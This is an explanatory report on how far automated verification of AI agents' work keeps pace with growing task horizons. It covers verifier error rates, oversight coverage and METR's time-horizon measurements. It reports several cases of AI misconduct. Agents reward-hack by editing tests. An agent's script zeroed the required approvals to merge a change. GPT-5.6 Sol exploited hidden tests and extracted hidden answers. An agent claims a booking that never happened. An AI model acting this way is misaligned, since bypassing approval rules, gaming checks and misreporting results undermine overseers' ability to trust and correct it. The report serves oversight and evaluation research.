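# Can automated verification keep pace with AI agents? Task horizons and the share of work checked without human review

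## Agents, verifiers and oversight coverage

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. To repair a program, for example, an agent opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The full record of these steps is called the agent's trajectory, or transcript. Agents already do most of the programming at some of the companies that build them. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code entering its codebase. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and others like it.

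A verifier is whatever decides whether an agent's work is right, such as a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define it as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a verdict, in the simplest case a 1 or a 0. Many verifiers return a score instead. Those described in *E-valuator* (2025) score each action while the agent is still working, and the score stands in for the probability that the run will succeed. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a verdict.

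Agents take on longer tasks than they used to and produce more work than people can read. This raises the practical question of how much can be decided without people, and at what error rate.

### A bug fix, from request to acceptance

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a worked example in which a website lets people log in with an empty password field. A developer describes the bug and assigns it to an agent. The agent reads the login code, changes it, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it merges into the main copy of the program.

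Tests usually come first. A test is a small program that runs the new code and compares the result with the expected one. In Anthropic's example, one test tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password value, and the repair passes only if both attempts fail. The project's older tests would normally run too, in case the repair broke something else. These tests are fast and take little compute, but a person may still have to approve the run. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, automated workflows need human approval by default when the platform's own agent, Copilot, pushes a change, because the workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators can now remove this requirement.

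The next check may be a model judge, a language model that reads the change, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a verdict or score without running any checks of its own. It can object to clumsy code that passes every test. A model that runs the code or opens other source files before giving a verdict is an investigating verifier. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a Copilot approval can count towards the approvals a project requires, although this option is off until an administrator turns it on.

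Human review comes last, if it happens at all. On projects that require approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply the required approval, according to GitHub's documentation. Reviewers differ in what they check. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) surveyed the two engineers at a London fintech startup where agents write much of the code. One leaves line-by-line reading and running tests to agents and automated checks, but decides the final wording of the review and whether to block the change. The other checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for overengineering. Both thought their reviews had mattered when they tried the change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. According to a conversation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published by the software developer Simon Willison, people still review critical changes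 by hand, while automated review increasingly handles the product's "outer layers".

### The specification gap

The developer wanted nobody to get in without a valid password. The two tests cover only two inputs. A repair that blocks only those inputs would pass both tests but still accept a single space as a password. This difference between what a check measures and what the person wanted is called the specification gap.

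*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats the gap between what a verifier checks and what someone intended as permanent, because every verifier is a proxy for intent and people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. The team's coding tasks included instructions that pointed to private chat discussions, and tests that required a typing error in the output because the original program had one. The gap can lead a verifier to reject good work as well as accept bad work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, and failed the evaluation as written.

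Agents can also exploit the gap through reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the intended work, for instance by editing the test. The Qwen Team compares the usual verifiers on how hard they are to fool and how much of the intent they capture. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they capture only a small part of the intent. Model judges capture more, but a model that is getting stronger learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on both counts, but expert review does not scale.

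Some human effort remains even when verification improves. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of verifying work from the effort of specifying it. In its model, the effort of specifying remains even when verification is perfect, because knowing whether an output is correct does not reveal what the correct output is. Human effort then shifts to the criteria used to judge the output. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a test written by the agent checks the right thing.

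### The result and the route to it

Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the airline's database. Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately. In their scheme, an agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome, because the user still has no product.

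The opposite mismatch is more worrying, because tests run on the finished code and cannot show whether the agent worked out the repair or looked it up. In coding tasks that the Qwen Team used for training, one of its models passed the tests in about 60% of runs overall, and in about 72% of the runs where it retrieved an existing solution. The retrieved repairs may well have been correct, and that could be enough for someone who only wants the bug fixed, but passing with them is not good evidence of the agent's own ability for anyone trying to measure or train it.

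The steps an agent takes to complete a task sometimes cause damage themselves. Manji found that a script run by an agent had set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the rule ten seconds later. The company counted this as a deliberate exception, but testing the merged code could not have revealed that the approval rule had been bypassed.

### False acceptance, false rejection and agreement

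A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) has figures for both. On a set of retail tasks an agent completed 229 runs, of which 137 were wrong and 92 right according to a reference check. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong runs and let 54 through, a false acceptance rate of 39%. It also rejected 16 of the right ones, a false rejection rate of 17%. (The paper itself counts 48 false passes, because in six of the 54 the agent never claimed to have finished.)

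Both rates differ from the error rate in the work that the recipient receives. Of the 130 runs that the verifier did not reject, 54 (42%) were wrong. Without the verifier, the error rate would have been 60%. The 42% depends on the agent as much as on the verifier, because an agent that made fewer mistakes would leave fewer for the same verifier to miss.

Some verifiers mostly err by rejecting valid work and others by accepting invalid work, so one error rate is a poor guide to the other. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write executable checks for agent tasks. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. Models that judge answers directly tend to accept too many wrong ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors. It cites a model verifier with 33.6% false positives and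 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. It also cites an exception, a scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Both rates presuppose that somebody knows which work is right. Often the only reference is an expert's opinion, and experts differ. Researchers then measure how far the verifier and the expert agree. Raw agreement flatters, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes that part:

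κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes items. The score is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

### Oversight coverage and its tolerance

Oversight coverage is the share of agent work that an organisation can accept or reject without human review while errors stay within a stated tolerance. The definition includes a tolerance because an organisation could otherwise reach 100% coverage by accepting all work unchecked.

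*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the closest formal version. A model proposes an answer, a verifier scores it, and the model may revise. The first answer to clear a threshold within an allowed number of attempts is released without human review; if none does, the task goes to an expert. Let r be the probability that a task ends in a released answer, and b the probability that it ends in a released answer that is wrong. The aim is to maximize r while keeping b/r, the error rate among released answers, at or below a tolerance α. Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts never reduces r, but it may raise or lower the error rate. The verifier's scores alone therefore cannot show whether a given threshold and attempt limit keep the error rate within α, so experts have to grade a sample of the answers that would be released.

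In a trial on questions about financial reports, with α at 5%, the average share of tasks automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert evaluations accumulated, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The model and the verifier stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from having more evidence about them. Coverage therefore depends on what an organisation can demonstrate about its model and verifier, as well as on how good the verifier is. The guarantee also assumes that neither the model nor the verifier changes afterwards, which is awkward when new models arrive every few months.

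Cho and Sun count only released answers as covered, and everything else goes to a person. The wider definition also counts work that a verifier rejects without human review, so wrongly rejected work has to count against the tolerance too. Otherwise a verifier could achieve full coverage by rejecting everything.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, considers the remainder, the share of output a human must still inspect. It warns that choosing the review threshold after the errors are known gives a lower share than any real reviewer could achieve. Setting the threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half gives a realistic figure. An organisation also cannot validate an agent once, as a laboratory does with an analyser, and then stop checking. *Research with AI Agents* points out that an agent working on research questions gets a different task with every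 call, so a coverage figure measured on one mix of tasks may not hold for another.

The share of work a verifier covers also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in hours. In an invented example, an agent completes 90 small fixes that would each take a skilled person half an hour, and ten features that would each take 20 hours. A verifier that is reliable on every fix and on none of the features covers 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the hours (45 of 245). The two measures will diverge wherever long tasks are harder to check than short ones. Cho and Sun count tasks, as do Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) for the "verifiable share" in their economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Company disclosures mix the units. In the figures that Pistillo and colleagues gather, OpenAI reports agent effort in workdays (5.7 for every workday of human labour in its research organisation), while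 the data on review are in trajectories.

### Unreviewed work and checked work

A low rate of human review can coincide with high coverage by automated checks or with none. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average software project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests with no human review, close to the 30.5% for pull requests from people. Neither figure measures how much of the unreviewed code had passed an adequate check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone had reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review. It also notes that maintainers sometimes read a change without commenting, so a missing record does not prove that nobody reviewed it.

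The record can also overstate how much was checked. At the startup that Manji studied, all 263 merges into the main codebase over two weeks had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent session using the technical lead's account, and nothing shows whether the lead or the session made the decision. Shortly before that period, a merge script that was reading the wrong status field logged four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that began before the merge.

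The most extreme figure comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who infer from voluntary company reports that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. But those monitors look for harmful behaviour, so the figure does not show how much of the agents' code was tested or otherwise reviewed. Work counts as soundly checked only if somebody has measured the verifier's errors on similar work and found them within the tolerance. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy a growing amount of work that fails this standard, because deploying it is profitable even when verifying it costs too much.

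### Three senses of keeping pace

Verification could keep pace with agents in task length, accuracy or volume. For length, a verifier must be able to check tasks as long as the ones agents can complete. Researchers measure the agents' side of this by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. For accuracy, the verifier must be right as often as an expert would be. For volume, checking must handle as much work as agents produce. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, enough to make the system that stores its code the main bottleneck in development.

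A verifier that can keep up with the volume of agents' work may still struggle with longer tasks. A test suite can handle almost any volume, but someone has to write tests that cover a month of work, and anything they leave out goes unchecked. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier for web tasks agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They measured this on browser tasks of up to a few hundred steps, so the result does not establish how accurate the verifier would be on a software project lasting weeks.

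Expert reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of work that agents produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes mechanical checks and reviews by a fresh agent with no memory of the work, but acknowledges that these reduce the load on people without making human review keep up with production. The same paper reports that human reviewers miss most deliberately inserted errors and agree with each other only weakly, so experts are also a less reliable standard of accuracy than they may seem. A reviewing agent may handle the volume but still have correlated error, which means it tends to be wrong on the same items as the agent it checks. Adding more reviewers of the same kind then catches few of the mistakes that the first one missed.

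## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Most figures for the length of task that agents can complete come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2025, METR found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. The time horizon therefore uses human working time to measure how difficult a task is.

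The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's methods and results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

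### From expert hours to a success curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one expert took two hours and another took eight, the length would be four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) rather than the ordinary average of five. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality tests.

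These experts start without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knew the project. A task at a two-hour horizon would therefore take an experienced employee less than two hours.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks. On a separate, larger set, it does six independent runs per task, roughly a thousand in total, and limits the time and amount of text the model may use in each run.

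METR then screens the runs for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have passed by reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide their scores. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and tasks need repair.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can take this form:

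p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

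### Reliability below the horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The example is close to a real case, since METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes. Twelve hours is three doublings of 1.5 hours, so the equation gives 3b = ln(0.8/0.2), and b is about 0.46. The same curve then gives the task length for any other success rate:

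| Predicted success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

The 44 seconds at the bottom of the table is extrapolated rather than measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and time. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in fifty had a faulty test that rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score 98%. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have moved together.

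Despite that uncertainty, an agent with a long horizon still needs checking. An organisation that tolerated errors in 5% of results could leave this agent unchecked only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. It would get half of 12-hour tasks wrong and about 69% of 40-hour tasks.

If b stays the same, the 50% horizon remains about 83 times as long as the 95% horizon, however much both grow. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the latest reported pace, the 95% horizon in the example would reach an eight-hour working day after about 21 months. By then the 50% horizon would be about 660 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. The agent could do a day's work with few errors, but people would presumably be giving it much longer jobs.

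Running an agent again does not remove the need to check its work. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would not help with the tasks it always failed. They could help with the mixed group, but someone would still have to pick out the attempts that worked.

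### Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks with new estimates for 14 models. The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
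| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

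The January values for the newer models are a little high. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon is also longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes given above, because METR measured that earlier figure on the original tasks.

Horizons at 80% success are shorter but have grown in much the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing a rise from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Mythos Preview.

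How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models go into the trend and which tasks METR used to test them. METR gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals where it reports them:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

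A doubling time of 197 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17. People who quote doubling times of seven months and three months may be reading the same chart from different starting dates.

The trend in both columns gets steeper as the older models drop out, so growth has sped up. Comparing the columns shows that some of the speed comes from the tasks. When METR revised them, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also moved to different software for running the tests, but a side-by-side comparison showed that this accounted for little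 of the change.

The 197-day figure combines METR's old estimates for models from before 2023, which it did not retest, with new estimates for later models. The 89-day figure has a different weakness because it rests on few models. The whole revised series contains only 11 models that set a new record when they appeared, and some of those date from 2023.

METR fits a constant doubling time because it matched the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola in METR's March 2025 comparison. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, would look the same in its early stages. METR sees no sign of levelling off so far, so the data cannot show where any ceiling would be.

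### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 replaces the spring figures as the best guide to the current state. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

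Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information's coverage of the update, as summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A 40-hour week is two and a half times the 16 hours at which METR's earlier tasks stopped giving reliable results.

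A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth in a year. It is between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated in January. Growth may have slowed since then, but this comparison can't establish that. METR changed the tasks again, and the January revision had moved the trend by about as much.

Some observers had expected a clear slowdown. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to the tenfold yearly growth in the essay's title, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though the prediction still has a year to run.

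An indirect estimate gives a similar horizon. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd worked from an index of general capability rather than from results on long tasks. Such conversions rely on a pattern among the models METR had tested, where the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is not an independent measurement because the conversion was derived from METR's own earlier data.

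The trend also mostly describes work that a program can check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined several measures of capability and found that three had sped up. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train on it directly. Epoch warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's researchers did not find any model-designed evaluation useful, and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

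### Too few long tasks

To locate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails, and the latter have become scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, shows how quickly such a set can become too easy for a model. It counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. With so few failures on the long tasks, curves with quite different horizons fit the results almost equally well. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours and extends much further above the estimate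 than below it.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. METR's January revision raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But when METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The wide intervals make the exact horizon uncertain, but there is little doubt that it has grown. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is five hours, well above the upper limit of 1 hour 46 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier. In an essay written after Opus 4.6 came out in February, the METR staff member no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. That forecast has held up, since the reported horizon was about a working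 week by November.

Measuring how long humans take requires more work as tasks get longer. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and more if any of them fails, since only successful attempts count. Estimating the time takes less work, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two shifts the task by one doubling on METR's scale, or 3.6 months of progress at the current pace. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out across many tasks, but consistently overestimating long tasks would make the newest models look better than they are.

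### Cheating and the people who rule on it

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks but could not settle on a time horizon. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

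METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

Which number is closest depends on what Sol would have done if it had kept to the rules. Scoring the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, though it perhaps could have solved some of them. Scoring them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It instead based its view that Sol was not far ahead of other models on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and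 on the long-term trend.

The 11.3-hour figure seems the most useful of the three to someone who wants to hand work to the agent, because a client who asked for a working program and received an exploit would call the job a failure, even if the model could have written the program. For someone worried about the most a model could do, the same figure may be too low.

The episode also shows how much the time horizon depends on human verification. METR chose tasks that a program could score, but programs still could not distinguish solved tasks from exploited ones reliably enough, so people decide the flagged cases. If METR had trusted its automated scores, its estimate for Sol would have been many times longer.

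METR's reviewers lengthen the measured horizon when they miss a cheating run, which then counts as a success, and shorten it when they mistake an unusual but honest solution for cheating. One wrong ruling on a week-long task affects the horizon a lot because there are so few tasks of that length. METR also notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can change how often a model cheats, so the cheating may be partly due to the test rather than the model.

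### Faster gains inside Anthropic

METR's horizon chart covers public models, while AI companies also use newer ones internally. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to unreleased models' results, data on computing and interviews with employees. Their report appeared on 5 November. According to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

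This is a change in how fast an index grows, not a measured change in the time horizon. If five index points still corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, index growth at 1.9 times the old rate would cut the doubling time for Anthropic's models nearly in half. Nobody has shown that this relation holds for the unreleased models.

The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR says the latter figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about two, but would not be surprised if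 the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Much of the case for acceleration rests on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 that left out the newest unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone also fit steady growth with a single jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

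METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stresses that this figure is uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the spending covers more than training compute, but they imply very different contributions from AI.

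In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's doubts about its own index. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could prove too low in the future if AI takes over more of the research.

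Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

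In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

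## Task horizons on real work and on work that is hard to score

Until its November update, METR measured time horizons almost entirely on tasks that a program can score. Whether a program can score a task also affects how well agents do on it, so the trend may be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the trend

A task can enter an automatically scored suite only if someone can state in advance what counts as success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own statement that automatic scoring restricts the form of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments. None of the original tasks involved working with or against other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes.

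Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That conclusion seems too harsh for well-specified programming, which resembles METR's tasks. It is more convincing for work such as deciding which program to build.

Training strengthens the effect, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Agents could therefore improve quickly on the tasks that METR measures and slowly on other work, and METR's chart would not show the difference.

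METR also mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years (METR, 2026). The suite is therefore unlikely to include work that will stay out of reach for a decade, which probably makes progress look broader than it is.

Horizons differ widely even among tasks that a program can score. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings. At the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, screen work would be 19 to 24 months behind, assuming it improves equally fast. METR puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

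On some sets of tasks, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance programming jobs, although price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs. METR's note does not explain this result.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures come from OpenAI's November update. The averages hide large differences between types of work, some of which appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

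| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents have the lowest success rate at writing code, which people can usually test, and the highest at watching training runs, which can take a person hours without being especially difficult. A low success rate on real work therefore doesn't mean the work is hard to check, because agents can fail often at work with a clear outcome, where a good verifier would catch the failures.

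In a September post covering January to July, OpenAI explained how it judged success. An agentic classifier, a model that can investigate a session rather than just read a summary of it, searched for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. It estimated, rather than measured, how long each task would take a person. The method changed before the November figures came out, so this description may not fit them in every detail.

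Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes brings back part of the selection effect. The tasks come from real work, but the success rate covers only those whose outcome could be established. If agents do worse on the excluded tasks, the published rates are too high for the work as a whole.

The classifier's own mistakes also matter, most of all where success is rare. If it passed 10% of failed tasks and rejected 10% of successful ones, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 45%, but a measured rate of 13% would mean a true rate of about 4%. Such errors could make part of the rise since March look smaller than it was.

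The September data also counted tasks as successful when a person had intervened. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI describes the November rates as what agents complete on their own, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Researchers can discard bad results and keep good ones if they can tell them apart.

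### Naam's case for horizons of minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task agents can handle in real research. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Google DeepMind's data, published with the Gemini Argon model, cover a single period, so they don't show a growth rate.

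Naam compares these figures with the horizons METR would be expected to find by now, given the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons are roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. He puts the gap at more than 100-fold for the original *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that forecast a very fast takeoff.

Naam's 16-minute horizon already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. He raised it above the figure taken directly from OpenAI's data because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

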